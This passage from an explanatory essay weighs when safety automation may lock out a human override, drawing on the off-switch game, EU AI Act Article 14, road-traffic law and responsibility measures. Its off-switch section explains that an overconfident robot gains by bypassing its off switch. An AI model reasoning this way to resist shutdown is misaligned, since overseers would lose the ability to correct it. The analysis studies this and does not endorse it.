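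The guarantee holds only if the quantities in the formula are accurate. If heavy rain cut the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared, a backup that began braking at 95 metres would still hit the lorry at about 18 metres a second. If a second learned model estimates the distance d from a camera image, the designer also needs that model's error rate, and so faces the testing problem again.

The method also needs a backup action that is safe in every state where the monitor might have to use it. Paul and colleagues' design has a related safeguard, an input filter that blocks images unlike those the network was designed for, so the network produces no estimate instead of a wrong one. But they classify losing steering information from all the cameras as catastrophic, just like wrong information, so blocking the images would not make the landing safe unless another system could steer. For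 takeoffs, a monitor could stop a model from braking after V1, but this would be wrong on the rare occasions when the aircraft cannot fly.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report, reviews runtime assurance and other ways to reduce the risk. It concludes that assurance and certification methods need to advance significantly before learned models can be used safely in critical systems.

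### Limits on what the model may do

A designer can also reduce the evidence needed by giving the model less to do. The runway network might work only by day, or only warn the pilot that the aircraft is drifting.

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with strict limits of this kind. It may take over supporting tasks when traffic is heavy, but keeping aircraft apart remains entirely the controller's job. In one mode the assistant only monitors and informs. In a second it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm it, and in a third it starts the action and the controller can veto it. These limits make a high error rate tolerable, because a wrong action should take up some of the controller's time but not bring two aircraft together. They also mean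 that the design doesn't help with critical decisions that must be made faster than a person can make them.

European regulators are only now starting to address that kind of decision. EASA's scale for AI, which is separate from the ten levels of automation, runs from Level 0, where a model processes information unconnected to any decision, to Level 3, where it may act with little or no human intervention. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* explains that a person can override the system at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. Level 3B is therefore exclusion in the strict sense. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations where the person is remote or absent, and took comments until August.

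ED-324, the industry standard for certifying aircraft equipment that contains AI, was still under development according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A manufacturer that wanted a learned model to abort takeoffs today would therefore have to work out much of the certification method with the regulator as it went along.

### The off-switch game

"The Off-Switch Game," by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a robot would do better to let the person it serves switch it off. The robot is unsure how much its action is worth to that person. This differs from misreading an engine sensor, which makes a model wrong about the state of the world.

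Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot announces the action and waits, a person who always chooses correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Letting the person switch it off is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, which is the average loss the person prevents.

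The gain comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. If the robot were certain that the action was worth 10, it would learn nothing from the person's decision, and waiting would be worth no more than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the robot is certain, waiting is optimal only if the person never errs. Otherwise the robot does better, by its own estimate, to bypass the switch.

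Now let the person choose wrongly with probability ε, whichever way the truth lies. With equal stakes V on both sides, the override condition puts the gain from waiting over acting at

V × (chance that the action is bad − ε)

In the example, the gain is 10 × (0.4 − ε), where ε is the person's error rate. It is 4 if the person never errs, 3 if they err 10% of the time, and zero if they err 40% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure the action is good, the gain falls to zero at an error rate of only 5%.

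Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general result for a robot whose estimate of the value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain = σ² × R − |μ| × C

Here C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and R measures how strongly the person's permission depends on the true value of the action. If lightning operated the switch, R would be zero and waiting could only lose value, because the interruptions would be unrelated to what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* argues that normal distributions and the original model of human error are typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

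In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. With more uncertainty than that, it was easier to stop but achieved less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, so a badly calibrated confidence score is dangerous here too, because the model that most needs a person to stop it may be the least likely to wait.

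### Adding delay to the game

The original game has no clock, and the person always answers. The extension here adds one and does not come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Let F be the chance that the person answers in time, A the value of waiting if the answer comes instantly, and D the value lost through delay when the answer does come. N is the value if no answer arrives in time, and B is the value of the robot's best immediate choice. The robot should wait when

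F × (A − D) + (1 − F) × N > B

Suppose that the stakes are still 10 and the person errs 1% of the time. In an ordinary task, nothing happens if nobody answers, so N is 0. In an emergency, silence means that the danger takes its course, and N is −10. Waiting is then worthwhile only if F is above these values:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value lost through delay | Ordinary task | Emergency |
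|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 34% | 75% |
| 60% | 2 | 51% | 86% |
| 95% | 0 | 96% | 98% |
| 95% | 2 | Never | Never |

It can therefore be a mistake to ask a person who is almost always right. If half of all pilots respond in the last two seconds before V1, waiting for their answer is the wrong choice in every emergency in the table, even when the robot is barely more than 50% confident.

Delay is a drawback only if the robot asks before acting. If the person can safely interrupt the action, the robot can start at once, and the off switch becomes an ordinary override.

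## Justifying the exclusion in law and assigning responsibility

A designer who wants to exclude the operator needs a written justification, called a safety case, that a reviewer can check before the system enters service. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's my role?* that a court may also rely on it after an accident to work out what went wrong and who should have prevented it.

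### What the written case contains

The table gives the main parts of a safety case, with entries for an invented example. A factory crane stops automatically when its cameras detect people in the path of its load, and the operator cannot release the brake for the next two seconds.

| Part of the case | Entry for the crane |
|---|---|
| Period and conditions | Exclusion lasts two seconds after an automatic stop. The same detection cannot start a second exclusion. |
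| Losses | A false stop can swing the load into another worker, so leaving one uncorrected is as bad as cancelling a necessary stop. |
| Time evidence | In surprise trials of false stops, 10 of 200 operators released the brake within two seconds (r = 5%). |
| Error rates | 1% of automatic stops are false (q). In trials of necessary stops, 6 of 2,000 operators wrongly released the brake (s = 0.3%). |
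| Weaker designs | A warning alone left too many operators too late. A two-handed release cut s to 0.1% but also cut r to 2%, so the override still did net harm. |
| Reasons to reopen the decision | More than 1.2% of stops prove false, the cameras or software change, or someone is hurt during an exclusion. |

The figure of 1.2% comes from the uncertainty in the trials. At 95% confidence, r could be as high as 9% and s as low as 0.11%. With those values, the override condition supports exclusion only while fewer than about 1.2% of stops are false. If the designer had tested 1,000 operators and three had wrongly released the brake, the estimate of s would still be 0.3%, but s could be as low as 0.06%. The limit on false stops would then be about 0.7%, below the actual 1%, and the designer would need a larger trial.

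The owner can apply this limit only if the crane records every stop. UN vehicle regulators adopted a similar requirement for self-driving cars in June 2026. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, store safety data in the vehicle and monitor performance after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises a related proposal that would also require a documented safety case.

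### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that act as safety components. The current text of its human oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

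Together these provisions cover all four of the operator's powers: disabling a function in advance, vetoing an action, interrupting it and reversing it. The list requires people to have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Without that qualification, the provisions would seem to rule out any exclusion. The Article also requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use.

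That much is in the text, but whether "proportionate" allows a designer to remove an override altogether is a matter of interpretation. No court can have settled the question, because the rule does not yet apply.

The Article's stated purpose for oversight favours exclusion. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an override that increases the expected loss works against that purpose. The stop-button provision also assumes that the system can halt in a safe state, which an aircraft past V1 may not be able to do. For remote biometric identification, the Act forbids any action based on a match until at least two people have confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act has no such rule for other systems, which suggests that they may act before a person confirms the decision. It does not suggest that the law allows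 a system the operator cannot stop.

The phrase "any particular situation" is an argument against excluding the operator, because it is hard to reconcile with two seconds in which the operator can do nothing. A regulator could also read "proportionate" as applying to how elaborate the controls must be, not to whether they must exist. A short exclusion is easier to defend than a permanent one if the operator can switch the function off beforehand and take over afterwards. The designer should still ask the regulator before relying on a reading that permits exclusion.

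The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these rules and changed which products they cover:

| System | How Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply | Directly, from 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Directly, from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits it because other rules protect people equally well |
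| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and machinery | Not directly |
| Safety components in civil aviation | The Commission must take it into account when writing aviation rules |

The crane counts as machinery, which the 2026 regulation moved to Section B. The Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, so the crane's designer does not yet know the exact wording of those requirements.

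High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Removing an override in a later software update could well count as a significant change, but this is also an interpretation.

### Drivers and the Convention on Road Traffic

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. The United Nations treaty record lists 91 parties, which do not include the United States, China or Japan. Inagaki and Sheridan noted in 2012 that if a person must always be in control, a car may not brake or block a lane change on its own, even when this would prevent a crash.

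The parties changed the driver-control rule with an amendment accepted in 2015. A system that influences driving now satisfies the rule if it meets international vehicle regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty therefore permits a system that the driver cannot override, provided that the vehicle regulations also permit it. They do not permit this for emergency braking, since the UN regulation requires carmakers to give drivers a way to interrupt it.

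The wording does not specify when a driver must be able to switch off a system that does not meet the regulations. A switch that works only before the journey might be enough, but a court could decide that the driver needs one that works during an emergency.

A further amendment, accepted in 2022, lets an automated driving system satisfy the requirement for a driver in countries whose laws permit it. The treaty defines such a system as one that controls the vehicle "on a sustained basis". Emergency braking lasts only a second or two, so it probably still falls under the 2015 amendment.

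Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports that regulators have also amended about 90 existing vehicle regulations, partly to cover future cars without traditional driver controls. Occupants without a steering wheel or pedals cannot override the car's driving. According to UN News, the 2026 regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. This resembles the simple condition for letting the machine decide, and the result of the comparison will depend on whether regulators count cases where competent drivers respond too late.

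### Blame when there was no time to decide

A law that requires an override can leave an operator with authority but no time to use it. After an accident, investigators may blame the operator for a decision nobody could have made in time. Inagaki and Sheridan consider it unwise to hold people responsible in such cases just because they had full formal authority. Ryan and colleagues call an operator who takes the blame for a machine's behaviour a "liability sink".

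In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but alerted its safety driver only 0.2 seconds before. Uber's software waited a second before responding to an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to respond, so the driver deserved some of the blame, but no driver could have responded to an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

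### Measuring the operator's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much of an outcome depends on the person. Let Z be the action that takes effect and Y the machine's own output. The person's responsibility is

Resp = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the possible actions have probabilities p, it is

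H = −Σ p × log₂ p

A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the final action, Z, that remains when the machine's output, Y, is known. The person's responsibility is 0 if no uncertainty remains, because the machine then determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of the machine's output.

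Suppose a machine chooses "stop" in half of all cases and "continue" in the other half, and an operator reverses 10% of its choices of each kind. The final action is still equally likely to be either, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

so the operator's responsibility is 47%. It is well above 10% because an occasional reversal makes every outcome harder to predict.

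Douer and Meyer's model has no deadline, but one is easy to add. Suppose the operator still wants to reverse 10% of the machine's choices, but the machine's choice stands if the operator is late:

| Operator responds in time | Choices reversed | Operator's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 10% | 47% |
| Half the time | 5% | 29% |
| One time in ten | 1% | 8% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

The operator has the same formal authority in every row.

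Douer and Meyer apply their measure to a weapon system in which a person has the final say on whether to fire. In their example, if the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's responsibility falls below 20%. A rational person mostly follows the machine in that case. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" can be misleading, because they give someone a role without ensuring any real influence.

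They also find that a person who must approve each shot can have the same responsibility as one who can only veto it. This no longer holds when time is short, because if the person doesn't respond in time, a system that needs approval doesn't fire, while one that allows a veto does.

The measure assumes a perfectly rational person who knows all the probabilities, and it averages over many decisions. It measures the operator's influence, not the quality of their judgement, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. The score, high or low, therefore doesn't settle whether an operator deserves blame for a particular act.

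If the operator is excluded, the score is zero, and the measure does not show how to divide responsibility among everyone else. *A mathematical theory of responsibility in decision-making of robots and artificial agents* (Carcaterra, 2026) covers machines that nobody continuously supervises, and instead bases responsibility on how the machine makes its decisions.

### Designers, owners and regulators

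Ryan and colleagues distinguish four kinds of responsibility: role (the duties that come with a role), causal, legal, and moral. Douer and Meyer's measure covers only causal responsibility. People usually deserve moral blame for a harm only if they helped cause it, but causing it is not enough. The law can also hold one party liable for what another did.

Someone is therefore still responsible for a machine's mistakes when the operator is excluded, but it may be hard to establish who. The suppliers of training data, the programmers, the managers, the owner and the regulator may all have contributed, which philosophers call the "problem of many hands". Ryan and colleagues recommend recording who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. For the crane, the designer could be responsible for the detection software and the two-second limit, the owner for maintaining the cameras, and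 the regulator for checking the safety case. The operator would be responsible only for choices made with enough time, such as switching the function off before a shift.

Such a record can also protect engineers. Ryan and colleagues write that, under UK law, people who diligently assessed the risks and followed good practice can argue that holding them liable would be unreasonable. But experts have not yet agreed what good practice is for systems that learn. And if everyone involved can show they were diligent, an injured worker may find that nobody is at fault.

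Ryan and colleagues cite the philosopher Munch, who suggests that a gap in responsibility may have a benefit because it spares individuals from unfair blame. But they reject leaving responsibility unclear, partly because people need to know what went wrong to prevent it next time. A legislature could meet part of both concerns by making the owner or manufacturer compensate an injured worker without requiring the worker to prove that anyone was at fault.

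### Authority for reasons other than safety

Someone could accept all the calculations and still want a person in charge, because they believe people are entitled to a decision-maker who can answer to them, even if a machine would kill slightly fewer of them. A company that writes a loss table decides in advance how much each kind of harm matters, and the people at risk may never see the table. A pilot shares the passengers' danger, can respond to their particular situation and can explain the decision afterwards. Article 14 partly supports this view, because it aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

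This is a good argument for keeping a person in authority when that person can actually decide. An operator with half a second cannot consider anyone's situation, and can only say afterwards that there was no time. Giving that operator authority makes the passengers no safer and gives them no better explanation. Douer and Meyer warn that the operator may also face unjustified legal liability and self-blame.

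The reply applies only to the seconds when nobody could decide. It gives no reason to exclude a pilot who has ten seconds, and it does not prove that anyone should use the machine at all. Douer and Meyer point out that society could choose to limit automation instead. People can also use their authority earlier, when they have time to think. A regulator could publish the loss table and let the people at risk challenge it. A named person could have the power to refuse to start the operation, just as a rocket's safety staff can hold a launch.
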